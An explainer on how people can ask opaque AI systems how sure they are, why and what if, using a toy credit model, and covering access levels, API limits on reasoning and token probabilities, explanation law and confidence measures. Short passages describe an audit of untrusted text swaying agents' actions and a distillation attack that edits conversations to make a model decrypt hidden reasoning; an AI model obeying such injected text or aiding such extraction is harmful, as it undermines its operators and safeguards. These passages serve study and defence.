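# Asking opaque AI systems how sure they are, why, why not and what if

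## The questions people ask of an AI system, and what counts as an answer

An AI system is opaque to a person who cannot inspect, or cannot follow, the path from its input to its output. Most people who deal with AI systems are in this position. A loan applicant sees a refusal but not the scoring model behind it, a doctor sees a risk score, and the user of a language model sees a paragraph of text. They can still ask how sure the system is, why it produced this output, why it didn't produce some other output, and what it would have produced from a different input. Explainable AI, the research field that deals with these questions, has many methods for answering them and less work on whether the answers are any good. What a method can do depends on how much of the system the questioner can see and run. But the questions need to be distinguished first, because an answer to one is easily mistaken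 for an answer to another.

### A credit model with two inputs

A very small model is enough to tell the questions apart. Suppose a lender scores each applicant with this formula, where income and debt are in thousands:

log-odds of repayment = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. A log-odds of L corresponds to a repayment probability of 1 / (1 + e^−L), so a log-odds of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The lender approves a loan if the probability of repayment is at least 0.5. For an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20, the formula gives 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, which is a probability of about 0.27, so the lender refuses the loan.

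How sure is the model? It estimates a 0.27 chance of repayment, and so a 0.73 chance of default. Those numbers are reliable only if about 27 in every 100 applicants with this score do repay, which cannot be determined from the formula.

A complete answer to "Why did the model refuse?" is the full sum: income added 4, debt subtracted 4, the constant subtracted 1, and the total was below zero.

The question "Why did it not approve?" is similar to the last one, but the person asking it has an alternative in mind and wants to know what prevented it. The total was 1 short, and either ten thousand more in income or five thousand less in debt would have closed the gap.

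What if income were 50? The log-odds would be 5 − 4 − 1 = 0, the probability would be exactly 0.5, and the lender would approve. Someone can get this answer by running the model again, without understanding the formula.

### Facts, foils and changed inputs

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what the field can learn from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) borrows the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative the questioner has in mind. A contrastive question has the form "why this rather than that?", and a why-not question is one that names its foil.

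The right answer depends on the choice of foil. Suppose the applicant's neighbour also earns 40 but owes only 12, which gives a log-odds of 0.6 and an approval. Debt explains why the lender refused the applicant but approved the neighbour, since their incomes are equal. Now suppose the lender approved the applicant last year, when they earned 52 and had the same debt of 20. Income explains why the lender approved them then but refused them this year. Both answers are correct explanations of the same refusal. Under Lipton's difference condition, which *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) restates, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that is absent from the contrasting case. The constant of −1 helped to cause the refusal, but it is present in every application, so it explains neither contrast.

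People often use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" interchangeably. Miller warns that "counterfactual" can itself mean two different things. A foil is an imagined outcome, whereas the counterfactual in a theory of causation is the imagined absence of a cause. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) distinguishes contrastive questions about why the system gave one outcome rather than another for a given input from counterfactual statements about what the outcome would have been if the input had been different.

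A contrast can be real, as in the neighbour question, where the neighbour exists and has the loan. Miller's later formal definitions include a variant in which the contrast case is true. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) calls this variant bi-factual.

Counterfactual questions come in two kinds. In a what-if query, the person changes the input and runs the system again to see the output. In a counterfactual search, the person chooses the output, and an algorithm looks for a small change to the input that would produce it. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) treats this search as an optimization problem. The algorithm usually minimizes a penalty for missing the chosen output plus a weighted penalty for moving away from the original input.

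Whoever sets the second penalty decides what counts as a small move. For the refused applicant, if only one number may change, the search returns an income of 50 or a debt of 15. If both may change and distance is measured in a straight line, the nearest approved point is an income of 42 with a debt of 16. All three results are true of the model, but an applicant might be able to achieve only one of them.

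A search result often answers a why-not question, which is how people came to treat the two as the same. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) defines the why-not answer for a classifier as a minimal set of input features whose change would alter the prediction. The credit model has two such sets, income alone and debt alone. The search finds how much each would have to change, which the definition does not specify.

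*Why this and not that?* (2025), a paper in formal logic, distinguishes the smallest reasons for an outcome from the smallest changes that would reach it, and points out that they do not always coincide. For example, a lender might approve anyone with a steady job, a clean record and a guarantor, and also anyone with collateral and an old account. An applicant with only the job and the clean record needs just a guarantor to be approved. But the shortest sufficient reason for approving anybody is collateral and an old account. An explanation built from shortest reasons would mention those two things, which this applicant lacks, and leave out the guarantor.

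### Are all why-questions contrastive?

Miller argues that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, the foil. His argument draws on a survey of more than 250 publications and has shaped much of the later work. People mostly ask for explanations of events that strike them as abnormal or unexpected. Someone who is surprised was expecting something else, and that is the foil, even if nobody mentions it. Listeners can usually infer it from context. In Miller's example, someone asks, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door closed. It fails if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well.

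Asking why the system gave one answer rather than another also allows a shorter explanation. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Explaining why it labelled a picture a beetle requires listing all the features, including the legs, eyes and wings. Explaining why it chose beetle rather than spider requires citing only the six legs. If the alternative were a fly, which also has six legs, the explanation would have to cite the eyes instead.

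The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose view Miller reports fairly, reject the universal claim that every plain why-question has an implied foil. They think people ask plain questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and contrastive ones when something unexpected has happened. This seems right, and it does little to weaken Miller's argument as applied to AI systems. An applicant who is unexpectedly refused a loan is asking a contrastive question, though an auditor who wants to know how the lender's model works may not be.

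A harder problem for system builders is that people usually leave the foil out of the question. Lipton argued that answering "why P rather than not P?" requires all the causes of P, so using "not P" as the default foil loses the brevity of a contrastive answer. The credit model has only two outcomes, so "rather than approval" is this kind of weak foil. That is why its "why" and "why not" looked so alike above, and why using the neighbour or last year's application as the foil made the question more specific. Miller also sees an advantage for the builder when a person names a foil, because it points to the part of the model they do not understand.

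Miller sorts explanatory questions into three classes by the reasoning they require, following Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". What-questions require association, which means inferring unobserved facts from observed ones. For example, someone who knows only that the lender refused an applicant earning 40 can infer that the debt was above 15. How-questions, in which Miller includes what-if questions, require intervention, which means changing something and seeing whether the event still happens. Why-questions require counterfactual reasoning, which means undoing what occurred and simulating an alternative.

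The upper two classes involve the same arithmetic in a formula with two inputs, but they differ once the inputs depend on each other. A what-if query that sets income to 50 leaves debt at 20, though a person who had really earned 50 might have borrowed less or more. "How sure?" has no class of its own in the scheme. Miller argues elsewhere in the survey that probabilities explain less well than causes do, so "The model put your chance of repaying at 0.27" is a poor answer to "why did you refuse me?"

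### From MYCIN to the question bank

The idea of asking a machine such questions is about fifty years old. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infectious diseases, used if-then rules that its builders had taken from experts. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number for how strongly its premises supported its conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply, which says that, given three properties of the organism already established, an infection from outside hospital would be strong evidence (0.8) for a certain family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the higher-level goal of identifying the organism. HOW shows the rule that established one of the three properties. MYCIN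 answers "You said so" when HOW is used on another property, which the physician had entered.

Users of MYCIN typed WHY to ask why it was requesting a piece of information, and HOW to ask what a conclusion was based on. A separate component took questions in ordinary English, including why-not questions, such as why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. It answered these by finding what had blocked the rules that would have led to streptococcus. Scott and colleagues list five types of question about a consultation, none of which covers what MYCIN would have concluded from different facts.

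All this worked because MYCIN had rules to print, which a model made of learned numerical weights does not. Even with the rules, MYCIN's builders had trouble interpreting questions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own retrospective, recounts that a simple question could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come earlier, and that MYCIN did not keep track of the conversation. In a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a consultation program.

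Lim and Dey later studied what ordinary users want to know about context-aware applications, which sense a person's situation and act on it without an explicit command. They collected questions from people online who responded to scenarios, and sorted them by the kind of information wanted: inputs, outputs, why, how, why not, what else, what if, certainty and control. Miller cites the work as showing that why-not questions are common. Questions about a scenario are good evidence of the range of things people want to know, but weaker evidence of how often users of a working system would ask each one. Lim, Dey and Avrahami ran a controlled experiment to test whether answers to such questions help users.

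Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, adapted the list to machine learning. They compiled a bank of typical questions that existing explanation methods could in principle answer, and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Besides why, why not and what if, the bank includes "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different prediction, which is a counterfactual search) and "how to still be this" (how much the input can change while the prediction stays the same). For example, the refused applicant, with debt at 20, stays refused at any income below 50.

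Their best-known finding is that practitioners struggled with tools that answered "why" but not "why not". One practitioner, who worked on a system for predicting clothing sales, had tried LIME, which fits a simple, readable model around a single prediction and lists the features that weigh most. LIME could report that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

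Practitioners in the study often ranked questions about individual predictions highest, but "why" and "why not" shared a single card in the interviews, so it is unclear from the ranking which of the two they wanted. What-if questions and the two "how to be" questions also shared a card. It ranked low, and only three of the 170 user questions in the interviews were of this kind, though several practitioners saw uses for such answers once they saw the card. Questions about performance ranked near the bottom, and practitioners dismissed confidence scores as giving users nothing to act on. All of these findings come from designers at one company speaking for their users, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge.

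Research at the time had the same gap as the tools. In *Explaining the Road Not Taken*, Shen and Huang (2021) reviewed 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 on explaining language-processing models and matched each paper's form of explanation to the question bank. About 75% used a form that could answer "why this prediction?" Under 1% used one that could answer "why P instead of Q?" Work on counterfactual explanations was already picking up when they wrote, and the matching is rough because it goes by the form of the explanation and not its content. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even if a fair number of papers were matched wrongly.

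### Three tests of an answer

We need to check whether an answer addresses the question, whether it is true, and whether it is useful to anyone. So far we have required only the first, but an answer that addresses the question can still be false, or true but useless.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the output. Simulatability is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the system's output on new inputs. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is overreliance.

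The credit model shows that an explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. "Your debt lowered your score by 4" is faithful, but nobody could use it to predict what the model would decide at an income of 50. If this lender's homeowning customers happened to be the ones with high incomes and small debts, "The model approves homeowners" would predict its decisions well, even though home ownership isn't one of its inputs. The full formula is faithful, and anyone who can do the sum can use it to predict the model's decisions. But it may not help a loan officer decide when to overrule the model, because the officer can predict every refusal without knowing which ones are mistakes.

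MYCIN is a real example of the first kind of failure. It printed the rules it used, so there was little doubt that its explanations were faithful. But when William Clancey tried to use them for teaching, he was surprised at how little they could do for a student, as he wrote in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983). The project's retrospective attributes much of the problem to the rules' lack of medical reasons why their conclusions followed from their premises. The rules were enough to remind a physician who already knew those reasons, but a student still had to learn them.

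An explanation can also make an AI system harder to understand. Shen and Huang report that, in an earlier experiment of theirs, showing people saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's decision, made them worse at understanding the classifier's mistakes.

Who sets the test also matters. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which argues that a decision is good without necessarily describing how the system reached it. He notes that a builder whose aim is trust may prefer the more convincing account to the truer one. Liao and colleagues found a milder form of this in practice. Some practitioners wanted explanations that would show users where a system fails, but product teams mostly worried that users trusted their systems too little, and wanted explanations that would increase adoption. A team that measures success by acceptance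 will count even wrong answers as successes if users accept them.

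## What an outside questioner can see and run

The credit model was easy to question because anyone could read its formula and run it on new numbers. A real applicant usually can do neither. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), an essay on opacity in machine learning, separates three reasons for this. The owner may keep the system secret from competitors or from people who would try to game it. The person asking may lack the training to read code. Or the system may be too complex even for an expert with full access, because it learned its rules from data and its training did not require them to be in a form that people can follow. One of her examples is a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. An expert can look at everything it computes, but its intermediate steps do not match the loops and strokes that a person would look for.

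A disclosed system can still be hard to understand. An applicant who can't do algebra gains little from seeing the lender's formula, and an expert who receives a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn its input into its output, still has to work out what they do. But secrecy limits which methods an outsider can try.

### Levels of access

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, record what happens inside it, change an internal value to see whether the output changes, and keep the same version for as long as they like.

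At the next level of access, the questioner sees probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible token. Some interfaces return the probabilities of the chosen token and a few runners-up, usually as logarithms, or "logprobs". A credit model's score gives the same kind of information. If the refused applicant tries an income of 45 instead of 40, the decision is still a refusal, but the probability of repayment rises from 0.27 to 0.38. Someone who sees only decisions learns much less from that trial.

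Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an interface may show all of it, a summary or nothing. A questioner with only query access can send inputs and read final outputs. Most loan applicants see only one decision and cannot run the model again.

| What the questioner has | How sure? | Why, and why not? | What if? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Train a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict errors | Change internal values and see whether the output moves towards the foil | Rerun the same version with the randomness fixed |
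| Token probabilities, or a score | Use the probability of the answer | Compare the probabilities of fact and foil as parts of the input change | Detect shifts too small to change the answer |
| Visible reasoning, or a summary | Look for doubts and abandoned approaches | Read the stated reasons, which may not be the real ones | Rerun, and compare the reasoning as well as the answers |
| Final output, with reruns | Repeat the question and count agreement, or ask for a stated confidence | Remove parts of the input, fit a simple imitation of the model, or ask it to explain itself | Rerun with a change, or search for a change that reaches a chosen output |
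| One decision, no reruns | Ask the owner | Ask the owner for reasons | Ask the owner |

These levels do not form a strict ladder, since an interface may show a summary of the reasoning and withhold the probabilities.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured what the weights add to token probabilities. They had three open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, solve mathematics problems and then judge whether each solution was right. The score available to an outsider was the probability the model gave to YES as opposed to NO. The insider's score came from a probe, a simple classifier that they trained on answers already marked right or wrong, to predict correctness from the model's internal activity at the moment of the verdict. Suppose a reviewer can check only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The probe then caught more of the errors in all six combinations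 of model and problem set, by between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. It needs a supply of marked answers, though, and it ranked answers less well when they trained it on one problem set and used it on the other. (Those comparisons also changed the numerical precision of the weights and the limit on answer length, so the problems may not be the only cause.)

An outsider who sees text but not probabilities also loses information. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether untrusted text sways AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. In one experiment they added a sentence that pointed to a wrong action, and labelled its source as trusted or untrusted. They measured each model's support for the right action as a sum of log-odds over its tokens. The wrong suggestion lowered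 that support by about 2.1 on average with the trusted label and by 1.1 with the untrusted one. But switching the label changed the action the model took in only 5.4% of cases, so an outsider who sees only actions would need many cases to notice an influence that is clear in the probabilities. The team also tried a text-only substitute, a forced choice between options, on two older OpenAI models. It separated high from low cases on GPT-4o-mini but not on GPT-4o.

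### What commercial interfaces return

In late 2026 the largest developers sell access that is close to the bottom of the table. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models states that the interface does not show reasoning tokens, though a developer can request a summary. The interface also returns "reasoning items", which carry the reasoning from one step of a conversation to the next, but the developer cannot read their contents. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, explains that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original reasoning. On the newer Claude models, the interface returns the summary only if the developer asks for it. Asking Claude to put its reasoning in the answer is unreliable, because several models may refuse such a request as "reasoning_extraction". Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with an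 encrypted signature and an optional summary.

So the "visible reasoning" row of the table now mostly means a summary. Even full reasoning may not describe what determined an answer, and a summary can leave out still more of the reasons. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* recounts how developers protested when Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, called the change "purely cosmetic" because it did not affect the model's performance. That is a fair point about performance, but the developers were complaining that they could no longer see where the model had gone wrong.

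Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error that several GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Others found that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned token probabilities with reasoning turned off, although requests for more than one alternative token often failed. In a second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted to use the probabilities as a rough confidence signal for classification labels. GPT-5.1 returned nine probabilities with a free-form reply but none when the developer required a fixed format, which most classification software needs.

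Users can no longer turn off reasoning on OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which rejects the request. If it follows the GPT-5 rule that token probabilities are available only with reasoning off, it gives none under any setting. This is an inference, because the developers tested models only up to GPT-5.4.

Anthropic offers a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude instead. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty.

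Google announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), which declared that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had suddenly stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1, and one of them lost it on Gemini 2.5 too. But *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned probabilities, while 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer interface lacks the settings for them. These are reports from individual users, and some of the gaps may be faults rather than policy.

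None of these restrictions applies to an open-weight model on the questioner's own machine, which is why both experiments above used such models. But a finding about an open model may not hold for a closed one, so a user of GPT-6.2 Astra can't settle a question about it by examining the internals of another model. VentureBeat describes businesses as choosing between a top-performing opaque model and a more transparent one.

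### Running the system again

Rerunning queries is the most useful option left to someone with query access. But language models normally pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so two identical calls can return different answers. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, but answers can still differ because servers process requests in groups, and the grouping can change how the arithmetic rounds. Anthropic's interface now rejects any temperature below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models, and its compatibility layer ignores the seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable.

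If a language model that assesses loan applications would approve a certain one in 80% of runs, two identical calls will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A single change of decision after a change in income is therefore weak evidence that income mattered. Running both versions many times and comparing the approval rates gives better evidence. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is at most √(0.5/n), which is about 22 percentage points for 10 runs and 7 for 100. A real difference of 20 points would be hard to detect with 10 runs and fairly clear with 100.

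That many runs can be expensive. The agent audit by Liao, Huang and colleagues scored every combination of eight pieces of context, which took 256 prompts for each of 450 tasks, or 115,200 in all. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. If each prompt took 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, running them all once would cost about $6,500, and running them 100 times would cost about $650,000. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the price list of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, running them once would start at about $80. Customers also pay for hidden reasoning as output, which OpenAI says can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer, so the real bill could be much higher.

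Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, slow the work further. When Gemini 1.5 was current, a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* hit a daily cap on requests for token probabilities after three calls.

Some interfaces now restrict what-if tests on agents. Suppose someone wants to know what an agent would have done at step 40 if a document it read at step 10 had been different. The direct test is to edit the document in the conversation record and let the model continue from there. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 returns an error if a developer edits earlier material and then sends back the encrypted reasoning that followed it. On four other recent models, the check applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Developers can drop the affected reasoning and continue.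 Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's interface removes it automatically in the same situation.

Either way, the test changes both the document and the model's access to its own earlier reasoning. Dropping the same reasoning from the unedited run would make the comparison fair, but then neither run would be the one that took place. Rerunning the agent from step 10 avoids this problem, but the agent may take another path and never reach anything like step 40.

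The system may also change between the first answer and the question about it. If the lender retrains its model in March, an applicant who was refused in February and reruns the application in April is testing a different model. Language models can also change while keeping the same name. Anthropic's *Release notes* for 3 November 2026 list a text watermark, a hidden mark that identifies machine-written text, in the output of models already on sale, including Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic announced that change, whereas the Gemini users describe losing token probabilities without warning. OpenAI's response format has a field that identifies the server's configuration, which would help an outsider tell whether two answers came from the same setup, but Anthropic's compatibility layer always leaves it empty. Anyone who plans to question an answer later should at least save the exact input, the settings,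 the model's name and the date.

### Why owners hold back

An outsider can copy a simple model with very few queries. The credit model takes three if the outsider can see its probabilities. The first query, with income and debt both zero, gives a log-odds of −1, which is the constant in the formula. The second, with an income of 10 and no debt, gives the weight on income, and the third, with a debt of 10 and no income, gives the weight on debt.

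Counterfactuals reveal the decision rule even faster. The refused applicant learned that an income of 50 or a debt of 15 would have been enough for approval. Both results lie exactly on the line between refusal and approval. An applicant who knows or guesses that this boundary is straight can work out from the two points that the lender approves anyone whose income is at least 10 plus twice their debt. The applicant still doesn't know the probabilities but can now predict every decision. A yes or no only shows which side of the line a case is on, so someone copying the model learns far more from each counterfactual. A model with hundreds of inputs and a curved boundary would take many more queries to copy, but each counterfactual would still provide a point on or near its boundary.

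Language model developers worry about distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Anthropic gives this as its reason for the check on edited conversations. A user could edit the text before an encrypted block of reasoning to get Claude to decrypt the block and print it. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns with thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the copies can acquire a model's capabilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in not being copied, so its account of its motives calls for some caution. But the attack it describes is specific, and OpenAI gives the same reason for removing reasoning items. The check also burdens honest questioners, and Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier turns has legitimate uses.

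Explanations can also expose other people's data. A lender that answers "why did my neighbour get a loan?" by citing the neighbour's debt of 12 has revealed that debt. A counterfactual search also reveals personal data if it returns the nearest approved customer rather than just the nearest approved combination of numbers. Exact confidence scores can leak information as well. Models often give higher confidence scores on records they trained on, so an unusually high score may suggest that a person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a clinic, that alone reveals something private. Anthropic cites private information as one reason the encrypted reasoning of its newest models works only for the account that produced it or one linked to it.

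Of the reasons for secrecy, gaming varies most from case to case. If the lender doesn't verify incomes, an applicant who learns that an income of 50 is enough can falsely report 50. But an applicant who learns that a debt of 15 is enough, and pays their debt down to that level, may have become a better risk. Secrecy prevents both the fraud and the repayment, while verifying the inputs would prevent only the fraud.

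### What the law requires owners to disclose

A person can have a legal right to an explanation only when a system makes or informs a decision about them. Such rights matter most to the applicant in the bottom row of the table and don't help a user who wonders why a chatbot got a date wrong.

In the European Union, the main right to information about an automated decision comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, the person concerned is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that included an explanation of the individual decision. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer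 a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result.

The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which is what a what-if query or a counterfactual search returns. The Court did not require explanations to take this form.

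Austrian law had, as a general rule, excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests case by case. This is a sensible way to deal with the copying problem, because an official can inspect a formula that the applicant never sees. It doesn't remove the problem, since any counterfactual the applicant receives still discloses a bit of the boundary.

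Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organization that uses the system. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right can apply when a loan officer signs off on a score. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

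It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act as passed in 2024 set the date at 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, which is an argument that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the chapter with the postponed duties also defines those systems, so Article 86 may be delayed too. An applicant refused in late 2026 can rely more safely on the GDPR.

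United States law imposes a narrower and older duty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, as it did with dozens of documents in 2025, but the duty comes from the regulation, which remains in force.

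The regulation does not require the lender to tell the applicant what would have changed the decision, and it leaves some freedom over which reasons count as principal. The official interpretation accepts several methods. Two of them compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. These are contrastive explanations with different foils, and they can give different leading reasons. Suppose the applicants who just passed have an average income of 44 and an average debt of 17. The refused applicant scores 0.4 points below them on income and 0.6 below them on debt, so debt is the leading reason. If the average over all applicants is an income of 60 and a debt of 20, the applicant scores 2 points below average on income and matches the average on debt. The lender could then truthfully and lawfully name income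 instead.

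## Estimating uncertainty from a system's outputs

A lender that names debt as the main reason for refusing a loan has not told the applicant how sure its model was. The model's estimate of a 0.27 chance of repayment only partly answers that, because it mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers call uncertainty "aleatoric" if it comes from chance or from ambiguity in the question itself. For example, two people with the same income and debt can fare differently if one of them falls ill. Uncertainty is "epistemic" if more knowledge would remove it. Here, the model has no information about the applicant's savings, and it may have learned its weights from too few customers.

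A system's next step should depend on whether the request is ambiguous or the system lacks a fact. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recommend asking the user in the first case, and looking the fact up or handing over to someone else in the second. An assistant booking "the usual hotel" for someone who has used two should ask which one they mean. If it lacks the hotel's phone number, asking the user probably won't help.

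The standard way to separate the two is to train many models on the same data and compare their predictions:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between the models

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. Suppose two credit models both give an applicant a 0.5 chance of repayment. Their predictions match, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gave 0 and the other gave 1, the average would still be 0.5, but all the uncertainty would be epistemic. A person with only one language model can't make this comparison, because the disagreement term is zero by definition. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. Most methods below therefore estimate only how likely an answer is to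 be right.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive a score of p, a share p are correct. The usual measure of how far a system falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts n answers into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

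where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC:

AUROC = P(a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one) + ½ × P(the two scores are equal)

Confidence scores can be perfect on one measure and useless on the other. Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If it instead gives each correct answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98, its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 0.986 when only 60% of its answers are right, so its ECE is about 0.39. The second system would be much better for someone who has time to check four of the ten answers, but it would badly mislead someone who has to decide whether to act on a single answer and has never seen the system's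 other scores.

The second system is also much easier to repair. Anyone with some answers already marked right or wrong can fit a correction that turns raw scores into realistic probabilities. Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression with a rising series of steps. A correction that maps 0.99 to 1 and 0.98 to 0 would make the second system perfect. No correction can help the first system, because all its scores are the same.

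The Brier score combines both properties in one number. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The first system scores 0.24 and the second 0.38. Another weakness of ECE, which the Brier score avoids, is that its value depends on how many bins the researcher chooses. ECE also tends to be too high when the bins hold few answers.

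### Confidence from a single answer

If the interface returns token probabilities, the simplest confidence score for a classification task is the probability of the label. For a longer answer, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if the answer is no less reliable. The probability may also be split among several wordings of the same answer. If a model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.2, all the probability is on Paris, but the most likely wording scores only 0.5. One can avoid this problem by asking the model whether its answer is correct and using the probability of "yes" as the score. Gulati and Wunder's experiment used this as the outsider's score.

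Most commercial interfaces don't provide these probabilities for their reasoning models, so the usual substitute is verbalized confidence, where the user asks the model to state, say from 0 to 100, how likely its answer is to be right. This takes almost no extra computation, but the numbers are coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values across the entire dataset, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

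This gives a user few thresholds for separating answers to accept from answers to check. On the film reviews, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. A user who needed 98% accuracy had to go to the next threshold and set aside 39.7%.

When token probabilities are available, they can provide a finer scale of confidence. A model that writes "95" had some chance of writing another digit in each position. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the stated number with its expected value over those digits. For example, if the first digit had a probability of 0.8 of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the second was certain to be 5, the confidence becomes 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 + 5 = 93. (This approximation treats the digits as independent.) The method gave at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets, and reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews now required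 setting aside only 28.1% of answers. The finer scale gives users more choice of threshold, but it barely improved how well confidence separates correct answers from errors, raising average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670.

### Confidence from repeated answers

Someone with only query access can also repeat the question. Suppose a user asks a language model ten times which river runs through a small German town. The model answers "Elbe" seven times, in various wordings, "Oder" twice and "Spree" once. The self-consistency of the answer "Elbe" is 7/10 = 0.7.

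Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers and not just the share of the largest group. The method, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, has three steps. The user samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and computes the entropy of the group shares p:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

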